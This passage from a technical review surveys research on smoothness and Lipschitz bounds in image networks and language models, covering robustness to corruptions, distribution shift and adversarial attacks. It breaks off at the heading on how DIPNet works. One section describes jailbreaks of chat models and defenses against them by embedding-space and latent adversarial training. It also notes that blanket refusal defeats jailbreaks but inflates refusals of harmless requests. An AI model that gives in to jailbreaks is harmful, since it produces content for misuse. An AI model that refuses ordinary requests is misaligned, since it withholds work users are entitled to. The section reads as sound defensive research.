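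- Pixel distance is a poor measure of meaning. Moving a picture sideways by a few pixels can produce a large L2 distance without making the object harder to recognise.

For new photographs, W is unknown and hard to estimate from samples. In the worst case, the estimation error shrinks only like n^(−1/d), the same very slow rate mentioned in the discussion of the law of robustness. The error should shrink faster for real pictures, because they vary in fewer dimensions than they have pixels, but whether smoothness helps with new photographs still has to be tested experimentally.

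### Noise and adversarial errors

Random noise is the corruption with the closest link to attacks. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a linear classifier. If it errs on a share μ of noisy copies of a picture, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then the decision boundary lies at a distance of

σ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).

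This is the radius formula of randomized smoothing, applied in reverse. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the boundary is 0.23 away, while a typical noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image has length 5.54. A linear classifier that fails on 1% of such noise vectors must therefore fail on some chosen perturbation that is 24 times shorter.

Ford and colleagues tested whether deep networks behave like linear classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the relationship between the two was close to that of a linear classifier. Training on noise and adversarial training each increased both quantities, though noise training had more effect on the tolerated noise level and adversarial training had more effect on the distance.

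They also use a theorem that holds for every classifier. If the error rate in Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is μ, then at least half of the noisy copies of a picture lie within σ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Making a network robust to attacks on noisy pictures therefore requires lowering its error in noise. But the theorem doesn't cover attacks on the clean picture to which the noise was added. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small attacks on clean digits and was no better in noise.

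Measuring accuracy in noise is also an easy way to check for gradient masking, since it needs no gradients. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, and none improved accuracy in noise.

Robustness to noise can be narrow. An ImageNet network trained with Gaussian noise classified 57% of pictures correctly at the highest noise level of the ImageNet version of the benchmark. It got only 10% right on the published files, which contain the same corruption but are saved as JPEGs, although a person can hardly see the difference.

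### Gains on fine detail, losses on fog

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain which corruptions get easier and which get harder. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes, such as a bright sky above a dark field, and high frequencies are fine detail. Noise contains more high-frequency change than natural pictures do. Fog and lower contrast mostly change the low frequencies.

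They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 in several ways and tested it on CIFAR-10-C. AutoAugment, in the last column, trains on a varied mix of transformed pictures, from which they removed the brightness and contrast changes. The distances are averages of those from Kireev and colleagues, and the accuracies are in per cent:

| Corruption | Average L2 distance | Ordinary | Noise training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
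|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Pixelation | 2.1 | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Shot noise | 3.4 | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 5.3 | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Contrast | 6.5 | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Fog | 6.8 | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Brightness | 7.1 | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 96.4 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | – | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

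Brightening and shot noise illustrate the third gap in the Wasserstein bound. Brightening moves an image about twice as far as shot noise does, but it lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 28.6 for shot noise.

Adversarial training raises accuracy by 23 points on glass blur and lowers it by 17 on fog. Part of any loss on corrupted images comes from the adversarially trained network's lower clean accuracy. Relative to each network's clean accuracy, fog lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 15 points and the ordinary network's by 6, while contrast lowers them by 10 and 14. At the highest severity, contrast also hurts the adversarially trained network more. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy there from 85.7% to 55.3%.

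Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on the averaging method. It raises mean accuracy from 77.3% to 81.0%. But the benchmark's official score divides the error on each corruption by the ordinarily trained network's error, then averages the ratios. Adversarial training is 8% worse than ordinary training by that score, because it more than doubles the errors on easy corruptions such as brightness.

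Yin and colleagues tested their explanation by adding single wave patterns of fixed norm to test images. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training made networks far less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) credits Tsuzuku and Sato with the same finding in the same year as Yin and colleagues.

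The explanation works less well for low frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the frequency profile of fog. It became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore fine detail but not low frequencies, because those carry too much of the content of natural images. On this account, extra smoothness helps when the network can do without the information that the corruption changes.

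### Smaller training budgets

Adversarial training can improve accuracy on corrupted images when the attack budget is small. Kireev and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a range of L∞ budgets. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was about 74.6% after ordinary training, 73.8% at a budget of 8/255 and 82.7% at 1/255, so the network that is most robust to attacks is not the one that handles corruptions best. By 2021 many researchers believed that adversarial training did nothing for corruptions, or even made networks worse at them, but Kireev and colleagues point out that earlier studies had used networks trained for the usual attack budgets.

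The next table compares the best setting of several methods. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. AugMix trains on mixtures of transformed pictures, and this version also penalises differences between the predictions for a picture and for its transformed copies. All figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
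|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| Gaussian noise on half the pictures | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 55.2 |
| AugMix | 95.0 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 59.3 |

On CIFAR-10, L2 adversarial training raises accuracy on corrupted images by almost nine points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 points. On the dataset with larger images, the gain is less than one point. AugMix does much better on both datasets without lowering clean accuracy. Training with Gaussian noise has an unfair advantage in this comparison because Gaussian noise is also one of the test corruptions.

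The best L2 budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, while most of the corruptions change an image by an L2 distance of 1 to 10. Smoothness in a small neighbourhood therefore went along with robustness far outside it, which would not follow from any Lipschitz certificate. Kireev and colleagues suggest that training against the worst small change also increases the average distance to the decision boundary, as Ford and colleagues had argued in the case of noise.

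When Kireev and colleagues tuned a gradient penalty, it helped only a little, and they conclude that it can't explain the gains from adversarial training. This is surprising, because at such a small perturbation budget adversarial training is nearly the same as penalising the gradient. The comparison isn't decisive, though, because their network probably used ReLU, as a standard ResNet-18 does, and ReLU can make such a penalty ineffective.

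A network trained only on pictures with noise of standard deviation 0.05 had its lowest loss near that noise level and a higher loss on cleaner pictures. Leaving half the training pictures clean and adding stronger noise to the rest raised accuracy on corrupted pictures from 80.5% to 85.0%. Adversarial training didn't have this problem, since the attacker can choose any change within the size limit.

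### New photographs

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether robustness to corruptions carries over to unaltered images. They ran 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions. The test sets included ImageNetV2, which other researchers had collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure.

Networks with higher clean accuracy also tend to do better on new images, so comparing raw scores mostly measures clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to ordinarily trained networks that predicts accuracy on the new test set from accuracy on the original. A network's effective robustness is how far its accuracy on the new set lies above this curve. If the curve predicts 64% for a network with 76% clean accuracy, and the network scores 66%, its effective robustness is two percentage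 points.

Across the networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions, which accounts for about 6% of the variance, and −0.05 with robustness to PGD attacks, which accounts for almost none. The networks differed in much besides smoothness, so a small effect could be hidden, but there was no sign of a large one. Only training on more varied data helped on several natural shifts, but the best network reduced the accuracy gap on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 points, and some networks trained on far more data gained nothing.

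The first of two exceptions was video. Taori and colleagues took a frame that the network should recognise, looked at the similar frames around it, and scored the network on the worst one. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on another. Neighbouring frames differ by small changes, so a smooth classifier should be more consistent across them. But these networks start from lower accuracy, and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were still less accurate than the ordinary version on the worst frames, by an average of 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 points on the second.

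The other exception was ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. On this dataset, one adversarially trained network with extra denoising layers had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. One possible reason, suggested by the frequency results, is that a network that relies less on fine texture should recognise a painted dog more easily. The denoising layers may also have contributed.

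*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) argues that adversarial training can also make a natural shift more harmful. Suppose a classifier must tell cows from camels using two features. The shape feature is +0.2 for cows and −0.2 for camels, and it always matches the animal. The background feature is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and it matches the animal in 95% of training pictures. Ordinary training can use the shape and reach 100% accuracy. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.3 can reverse the shape feature but not the background, so adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the background, which gives 95% accuracy with or without an attack. In a country where half of the cows stand on sand and half of the camels on grass, the robust classifier's accuracy falls to 50%, while the ordinary classifier's stays at 100%.

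The background has a larger margin for the same slope, so relying on it gives a higher ratio of margin to slope, and so more protection against attacks, even though it is the wrong feature here. Consistent with this, the twenty adversarially trained networks tested in the paper relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did.

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether robustness to attacks survives a distribution shift by attacking 706 robust models on 23 kinds of shifted pictures. Accuracy under attack fell sharply on the shifted pictures, but it rose almost linearly with accuracy under attack on the original pictures, so progress on the usual benchmarks does partly carry over. This doesn't contradict Taori and colleagues, who measured accuracy on new photographs without attacking them.

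Later progress in accuracy on new photographs has come mainly from data. Kireev and colleagues cite a 2021 result in which training on a very large set of captioned images, with no penalty on the slope or curvature of the loss, substantially improved robustness to several shifts, including corruptions.

### Studies that target smoothness directly

Other studies measure or impose smoothness directly and then test the networks under shift. *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance* (Ng, Hulkund and colleagues, 2022) applies many random transformations to a test input and records the share of copies that get the most common label. If 9 of 10 copies of a picture are labelled "cat", the score is 0.9, whether or not the picture shows a cat. Across more than 4,600 image and text classifiers, those with higher average scores tended to be more accurate on new domains.

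This is a form of smoothness along directions that a person has chosen because they preserve meaning, such as a small rotation, so it avoids the main weakness of pixel distance. It isn't sufficient on its own, though, because a constant classifier scores 1 on every input.

A theoretical version comes from Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*. They divide all possible examples into K cells. Let ϵ be the most that the loss can differ between a training example and any other example in its cell, and let M be the largest possible loss. The loss on the new distribution is then at most the training loss plus three terms:

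- M times the difference between the shares of old and new examples in each cell, added up over the cells
- 2ϵ
- a sampling term that grows like M√(K/n) for n training examples.

A shift that moves examples only within their cells leaves the first term at zero, so a network with a small ϵ tolerates it. But it is hard to choose a K that keeps both ϵ and the sampling term small. With 50,000 examples and only 1,000 cells, the sampling term is already about half of M. Yet so few cells must be very large to cover the space of images, so ϵ is unlikely to be small.

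ϵ measures smoothness over the input, and nobody can compute it for distributions they haven't seen. Zou and colleagues therefore bound it by a sharpness measure over the weights, which needs only the training set. They prove the link for networks with one hidden layer of random, fixed ReLU units, where training changes only the output weights. The measure is the same kind of relative flatness that Walter and colleagues used, and in deep networks it depends heavily on confidence. For such networks the theorem is a reason to look for a connection, but it doesn't establish one.

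ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, constrained the Lipschitz bound during training and then added Gaussian noise to the MNIST test digits. Their network had a bound of 9.8 and 97.1% clean accuracy, compared with 140.6 and 96.5% for ordinary training. They report that it was the most accurate of the networks they compared at every noise level.

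The certificate can't account for this. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the 784 pixels of a digit has a length of about 2.8. With L = 9.8, guaranteeing a prediction against every change of that length requires a margin of 39. The constraint probably made the network less steep in typical directions as well as in the worst one. Noise on handwritten digits is the easiest case for a smooth network, and digits from other writers or scanners would be a harder test.

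*Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* combines a smoothness penalty with measurements of smoothness. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* penalises the difference between the class probabilities for a picture and for noisy copies of it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For weak noise, the average penalty is approximately

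(σ²/2) Σ pⱼ ‖∇ₓ log pⱼ‖²,

where pⱼ is the probability of class j. This is a slope penalty that counts each class in proportion to its probability. On CIFAR-10 the trained network did have a smaller input gradient and lower curvature than an ordinary one. Its accuracy on three kinds of noise other than Gaussian was 90.9%, compared with 60.3% for ordinary training and 79.3% for adversarial training. Clean accuracies were 93.6%, 94.3% and 85.8%.

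Smoothness near the data therefore came with a 30-point gain and almost no downside. However, the shift was again noise, and the network had trained on closely related noise. Across all corruptions, combining the penalty with more varied augmentation gave the best results.

### When smoothness hides unfamiliar inputs

A network that sorts cats from dogs should flag a picture of a truck as unfamiliar instead of classifying it. Many detectors identify unfamiliar inputs by measuring how far an input's last-layer features are from those of the training pictures.

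An upper bound on slope can make such a detector less reliable, because it keeps similar pictures close together in feature space without keeping different pictures apart. If the network discards everything except the shape of the ears, a truck may get the same features as a dog, a failure researchers call feature collapse. This can happen even with the orthogonal layers and sorting units described earlier. Sorting turns both (1, 2) and (2, 1) into (2, 1), so two distant inputs can get identical features even though small changes keep their length.

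Some methods therefore also set a lower bound on sensitivity, so that for features h and constants a and b,

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) penalised gradients that were too small as well as those that were too large. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) used the structure of a ResNet, in which each block computes x + g(x). If g has a Lipschitz constant c below 1, the block multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at least 1 − c and at most 1 + c. Across ten blocks with c = 0.1, these bounds compound to 0.35 and 2.6. With c = 0.5 they are 0.001 and 58, which guarantees very little.

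The lower bound can't hold for a whole network whose features have fewer dimensions than its input, because a continuous map into fewer dimensions must send some different inputs to the same point. The bound also preserves pixel distance, so it keeps irrelevant differences such as brightness as well as those that separate a truck from a dog. A classifier should ignore as many irrelevant changes as possible, but a detector needs some of that information to recognise that an input is new.

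## Language models: robustness and the cost on reasoning benchmarks

Text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts the way a pixel can. The smallest possible edit adds, deletes or replaces one character or one token (the word or piece of a word that a language model reads as a unit). Adding just the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a model that barely reacted to small edits would often be wrong. To ask whether a language model is smooth, we therefore first have to choose how to measure the distance between texts.

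### Two distances between texts

The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, between two texts is the smallest number of characters you must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. "The film was good" becomes "The film was not good" with four insertions. If one edit can change the margin by at most L, then fewer than M/L edits cannot change a prediction with margin M.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses this idea in LipsLev, a convolutional text classifier far smaller and simpler than a large language model. An insertion shifts every later character, but a convolution processes only short windows, and adding up its outputs over all positions removes most of the effect of the shift. An insertion therefore affects the result mainly through the few windows that contain it. On AG News, a set of news items in four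 categories, LipsLev had a certified accuracy of 38.8% against one edit and 13.9% against two. A classifier that always chose the same category would have a certified accuracy of about 25% against any number of edits, which is higher than LipsLev's at two.

The second distance uses embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to tokens. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so the gradients, penalties and attacks used for images also apply. But most points between two embeddings correspond to no text. Words with different meanings, such as "good" and "bad", can also have nearby embeddings because they appear in similar contexts.

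The last step of a language model is smooth in this sense. It multiplies a vector for the whole context by each token's embedding to get that token's logit. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that if no embedding is longer than L, moving the context vector by a distance s changes each logit by at most Ls. The logarithm of any next-token probability then changes by at most 2Ls. The difficulty is in the many earlier layers, which compute the context vector from the tokens.

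### Why attention has no global bound

Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers give each token a weighted average of information from other tokens. The weights depend on exponentials of dot products. Suppose that tokens are single numbers and a token x attends to two others, a and −a, with weights proportional to e^(ax) and e^(−ax). The output is a·tanh(ax), which has a slope of a² at x = 0. Since a can be any number, no constant bounds the slope for all inputs. Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that standard dot-product attention has no such bound, known as a global Lipschitz constant.

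A finite vocabulary has bounded embeddings, so attention can still have a finite Lipschitz constant on the inputs it receives. In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) use a bounded input region to design a layer that subtracts a multiple η of the attention output from the token. In the example, this gives x − ηa·tanh(ax), whose slope at zero is 1 − ηa², which stays between −1 and 1 if η is at most 2/a². They prove that, for a fixed context, such a layer never increases the distance between two tokens. They also prove that deep networks of these layers can approximate any function that is 1-Lipschitz in the token and Lipschitz in the context.

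The theorem uses the Wasserstein distance to measure changes to the context, which is awkward for language. Moving one token in a context of 1,000 counts a thousandth as much as moving all of them equally far. This makes the theory independent of text length, but with a fixed Lipschitz constant, the most that a single "not" can change the output shrinks as the text gets longer. Like the results on 1-Lipschitz image networks, the theorem shows what such a network can represent but not what it will learn in training.

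### Transformers trained with an enforced bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers of up to 145 million parameters while enforcing a Lipschitz bound throughout training. They removed layer normalization, which rescales activations, and capped the norm of every weight matrix at a chosen value σ after each training step. They also made two other changes to the architecture.

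The first change was to divide the dot products in attention by the dimension d instead of the usual √d. For random vectors with 64 entries of variance 1, a typical dot product has magnitude about 8, but if the vectors are perfectly aligned, it is about 64. Dividing the aligned product by √64 gives 8, and e⁸ is nearly 3,000, so one token can dominate the average. Dividing it by 64 gives 1, and e¹ is only about 2.7. With this scaling, attention is 1-Lipschitz as long as its inputs have norm 1.

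The second was the weighted average of a block's input and output that Chiron and colleagues also used. If the network before a block has constant L and the block has constant B, the constant after the block is at most (1 − α)L + αLB, where α is the weight on the block's output. The bound doesn't grow if B = 1, but with σ = 16, a block of two ordinary layers has B = 16 × 16/1.13, or about 227. With α = 1/12, each such block multiplies the bound by about 20, and twelve multiply it by more than 10¹⁵. Attention blocks can increase the bound far more, because their own bound grows with the size of their inputs, and the limit on that size rises from layer to layer.

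Newhouse and colleagues trained on internet text and started from a heavily optimised version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly:

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.28 | 148,480 |
| σ = 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.05 | 14 |
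| σ = 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.57 | 292 |
| σ = 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.28 | 160 |

A loss of 5.05 is equivalent to choosing evenly among 156 tokens, and a loss of 3.28 to choosing among 27. The tight bound therefore makes the model much worse at predicting the next token. The model that matches the baseline needed four times as much text, and its bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to be a useful guarantee.

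Even the bound of 10 guarantees little. Newhouse and colleagues measure the size of a vector by the root mean square (RMS) of its entries. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, each with its own logit, and a small RMS change across all the logits can include a large change in two of them. If the bound applies to the logits in this norm, an RMS change of r in the embeddings can shrink one token's logit lead over another by up to 10 × √(2 × 50,000) × r, or about 3,160r. The bound then guarantees that a lead of 5 survives only if r is below about 0.0016. Two unrelated embeddings of RMS size 1 differ by about 1.4, so the guarantee covers practically no replacement of one word by another.

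The true Lipschitz constant of the model with the largest bound, 10²⁶⁴, is probably far below that bound. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation exceeded 160, so the growth the bound allows didn't occur. But small activations don't prove a small slope, since a function can stay between −1 and 1 and still oscillate very fast. Measuring how much the outputs change when the embeddings change would test this more directly.

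A tight bound reduced performance much less on easier text. A transformer with about 2 million parameters and a bound below 2, trained on Shakespeare, had 60% accuracy and a loss of 1.29, compared with a loss of 1.47 for a published baseline. Newhouse and colleagues caution that this baseline may not be carefully tuned, and it also used a different optimiser.

These accuracies measure how often a model predicts the continuation that the author chose. Even an excellent model often fails, because many sentences have several good continuations. Reasoning benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, instead count correct final answers after several steps. A 145-million-parameter model would solve very few of these problems with or without a bound, so the drop from 39.4% to 21.2% can't be converted into a loss on GSM8K.

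Newhouse and colleagues tested adversarial attacks on two simple image networks trained on CIFAR-10. Both had about 45% clean accuracy, but their Lipschitz bounds were 15.2 and 7,618.8. Under L2 attacks on 2,000 test images, the network with the lower bound lost accuracy more slowly as the allowed perturbation grew. These bounds use the RMS norm, which gives larger values here than the L2 norm used for image networks earlier. With 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, they correspond to L2 bounds of about 0.87 and 435. The comparison is useful because clean accuracy was equal, but the networks were also trained with different optimisers, and 45% is low for CIFAR-10. Because the test used images, it doesn't show that a bounded transformer resists attacks on text.

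### Smoothness penalties during fine-tuning

Penalties on the embeddings are easier to add to an existing language model than a hard bound. Two methods from around 2020 established the approach on BERT and RoBERTa, which have between 110 million and about 355 million parameters. SMART, by Jiang and colleagues, searches for a small change to the embeddings that alters the model's predictions as much as possible, then penalises the difference in predictions, much as TRADES does for images. FreeLB, by Zhu and colleagues, uses several gradient steps to perturb the embeddings in a way that raises the loss, then trains the model on them. It was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary text. On GLUE, a collection of sentence-understanding tasks, it raised BERT's average score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8. These small gains are notable because adversarial training usually lowers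 clean accuracy on images.

*From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jukić and Šnajder, 2025) introduces JacHess, a method that penalises slope and curvature directly. It adds the norms of every layer's Jacobian and Hessians to the training loss. The Jacobian contains the slopes of the layer's outputs with respect to the embeddings, and the Hessians describe the curvature of those outputs.

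These matrices are too large to compute in full, so JacHess estimates their norms by random sampling. For a Jacobian J, it draws a random vector v with independent standard normal entries and computes vᵀJ in one backward pass. The squared length of vᵀJ equals, on average, the sum of the squared entries of J, so a few draws are enough to estimate the norm of J. For the Hessians, JacHess also samples only some of each layer's outputs. This penalty covers all directions together, while SMART searches for the single worst direction.

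Jukić and Šnajder fine-tuned five models on eight GLUE tasks, with at most 10,000 labelled examples for the larger tasks. The best version of JacHess applied the penalty to 1,000 additional unlabelled texts. They also tested the models after replacing 20% of the tokens with a marker for an unknown word. The average scores for four of the models were:

| Model | Ordinary, clean | JacHess, clean | Ordinary, 20% replaced | JacHess, 20% replaced |
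|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.2 | 78.3 | 67.1 | 72.9 |
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 69.4 | 73.9 | 61.3 | 70.4 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 84.4 | 87.0 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 86.8 | 89.5 | 78.6 | 82.9 |

JacHess raised clean scores by 2.6 to 4.5 points on four models and by 2.0 points on the fifth, an OPT with 1.3 billion parameters. The additional texts account for part of this, since JacHess gained 0.8 to 3.0 points when it used only the training texts. Further pretraining on unlabelled texts from the task, without a smoothness penalty, gained 0.7 to 2.8 points. The full method beat this pretraining by 0.6 to 2.0 points on all five models, so the penalty seems to help beyond the extra data.

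The gain in robustness is less clear. Replacing tokens lowers the larger OPT model's score by 5.7 points with or without JacHess, so JacHess's whole advantage on the altered text comes from a higher score on clean text. For Llama 2, JacHess reduces the drop from 8.2 to 6.6 points. Only the two small models become much less sensitive to token replacement.

The same caution applies to new domains. Jukić and Šnajder trained models on one data set and tested them on another with the same task, such as film reviews from a different source. Across six such pairs, JacHess raised Llama 2's scores by 3.4 points on average, not much more than the 2.7-point gain on familiar text. Unknown-word markers and random noise in the embeddings aren't adversarial attacks, so these experiments don't show how JacHess would perform against them.

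More smoothing can hurt performance. Llama 2's GLUE score fell from 89.5 to 88.0 when the penalty covered the curvature of 50 outputs per layer instead of 10. The way the penalty was distributed over layers mattered even more. Penalising the smoothest layers most strongly worked best, while concentrating the penalty on the roughest layers reduced the score to 81.9, well below ordinary fine-tuning. The model may depend on what the rough layers compute, although Jukić and Šnajder didn't test this explanation. GLUE mostly tests short judgements about one or two sentences, so these scores don't show how the penalty would affect mathematics or long chains of reasoning.

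### Adversarial training and refusals

The usual attack on a chat model is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it should refuse. Ordinary adversarial training takes a lot of compute because it has to search for these prompts token by token. Adversarial training in embedding space instead uses a few gradient steps to find a small change to a harmful request's embeddings that makes a harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to refuse despite the change. A second part of the loss, computed on harmless requests, is meant to preserve the model's other abilities. Latent adversarial training does the same with the activations between layers.

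In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) trained models of 2 to 7 billion parameters in this way. The models became much more resistant to jailbreaks made of real tokens, even though the attacks used in training changed only embeddings. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) reported similar gains from latent adversarial training of Llama chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In both studies, the models largely kept their scores on general-ability benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

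A model that refuses every request can't be jailbroken, just as no attack can change the label of a constant classifier. Multiple-choice tests can miss excessive refusal, so evaluators also need to count refusals of harmless requests, as Xhonneux and colleagues did.

Refusals can also look like a loss of reasoning ability. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 mathematics problems before adversarial training and 70 afterwards. If it now refuses 12 problems, its accuracy on the 88 it attempts is still about 80%, so its reasoning may be no worse, unless it refused mainly the hard problems. If it still attempts all 100, the drop means that it reasons worse. A useful report gives each model's shares of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals.

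Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, may lose more accuracy. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned such models on examples of safe answers and found that their accuracy on mathematics and science problems fell. But this training didn't target smoothness. The experiments with adversarial training don't isolate smoothness either, because that training also teaches the model what to refuse. Measuring the effect of smoothness itself would require fine-tuning two copies of a reasoning model on the same examples, adding a slope penalty to one, and comparing their accuracy on GSM8K or harder problems.

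### Wide basins in weight space

Chat models tolerate random changes to their weights much better than their vulnerability to jailbreaks might suggest. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the weights of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Scores on MMLU, GSM8K and tests of coding and safety hardly changed until the noise reached a certain level, then collapsed. They call the flat region a basin. They found no basin in the worst direction, where a tiny change to the weights destroyed every ability. Image classifiers similarly tolerate random noise in their inputs much better than adversarial attacks.

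Chen and colleagues also claim that a wide basin limits a model's sensitivity to its input. Replacing one token by another has the same effect as overwriting the first token's embedding with the second's, and the embeddings are part of the weights. They can therefore apply the randomized-smoothing formula to the weights. Let p be the average score of the model under weight noise of standard deviation σ, and let D be the combined distance between the old and new embeddings. After the replacement, the average score is approximately at least

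Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ).

For the safety test on Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues established p ≥ 0.9 at σ = 0.003. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, the guaranteed score stays above one half only while D is below 0.003 × 1.28, or about 0.004. They say few replacements have such a small effect. One that does is swapping a word for the same word with a space in front. An attacker can avoid the guarantee by choosing other tokens.

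The argument also doesn't cover an attack that replaces only one of several occurrences of a token, because overwriting an embedding changes all of them. The formula applies to a model with freshly randomised weights, not to the original. Chen and colleagues call this part of their analysis heuristic and restrict it to the first layer. When they widened the basin of a 127-million-parameter model by adding noise to its weights during pretraining, the model forgot less during later fine-tuning, but this is evidence about changes to the weights, not about adversarial text.

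### Attacks and unfamiliar text

For images, robustness to attacks hardly predicted accuracy on new photographs. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) looked for a relationship between the two kinds of robustness in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and in Mixtral 8x7B, which has about 45 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks of adversarially altered text and two that they assumed to be out-of-distribution: product reviews from the Indian retailer Flipkart and a set of medical diagnoses.

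They compared the plain models with the same models under two kinds of prompting, without retraining. In one, the model inspects the input for suspicious or unusual words, cleans it up and checks its own answer. In the other, it rewrites the input to resemble given examples. For each model, they fitted a line through the rescaled accuracies on the two kinds of benchmark. The slope was about zero for the smaller Llama, negative for the larger one and positive for Mixtral.

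These slopes are very uncertain because each pair of benchmarks supplies only three or four points, so a single result can determine a slope's sign. With the larger Llama, cleaning up the input lowered accuracy on one adversarial benchmark from 77.4% to 58.3% and raised it on the Flipkart reviews from 75.7% to 80.5%. Yang and colleagues say this strongly influenced the negative slope. The medical benchmark has only 100 cases, so a score of 40% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

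One of the medical scores also looks like a misprint. For the smaller Llama with rewriting, the accuracy is listed as 60.0% but the recall as 16.0%, while the two are identical in every other entry for that benchmark. If the true accuracy is 16.0%, the rescaled points for this model change considerably.

Researchers also can't easily tell which texts differ from a language model's training data, because developers rarely publish all of that data. Yang and colleagues suggest that the Flipkart reviews may be closer to Mixtral's training data than to Llama's, which could explain part of the difference between the models. They consider their conclusions provisional. They also didn't measure smoothness, and prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so even a reliable correlation wouldn't show whether a smoother language model handles attacks or unfamiliar text better.

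## DIPNet: one method tested on attacks, shift and reasoning

None of the language-model studies above isolates the effect of smoothness on multi-step reasoning. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned three language models with DIPNet, which adds noise of a learned size in every layer, and report higher accuracy on GSM8K. They also report gains on ordinary test images, under attack and under distribution shift. If these gains hold, DIPNet would be a rare method that improves robustness without lowering clean accuracy. But their main theorem fails for the most common kinds of layer, they attack the training images instead of the trained network in their image experiments, and two of the three gains on GSM8K are smaller than the sampling error.

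### How DIPNet works

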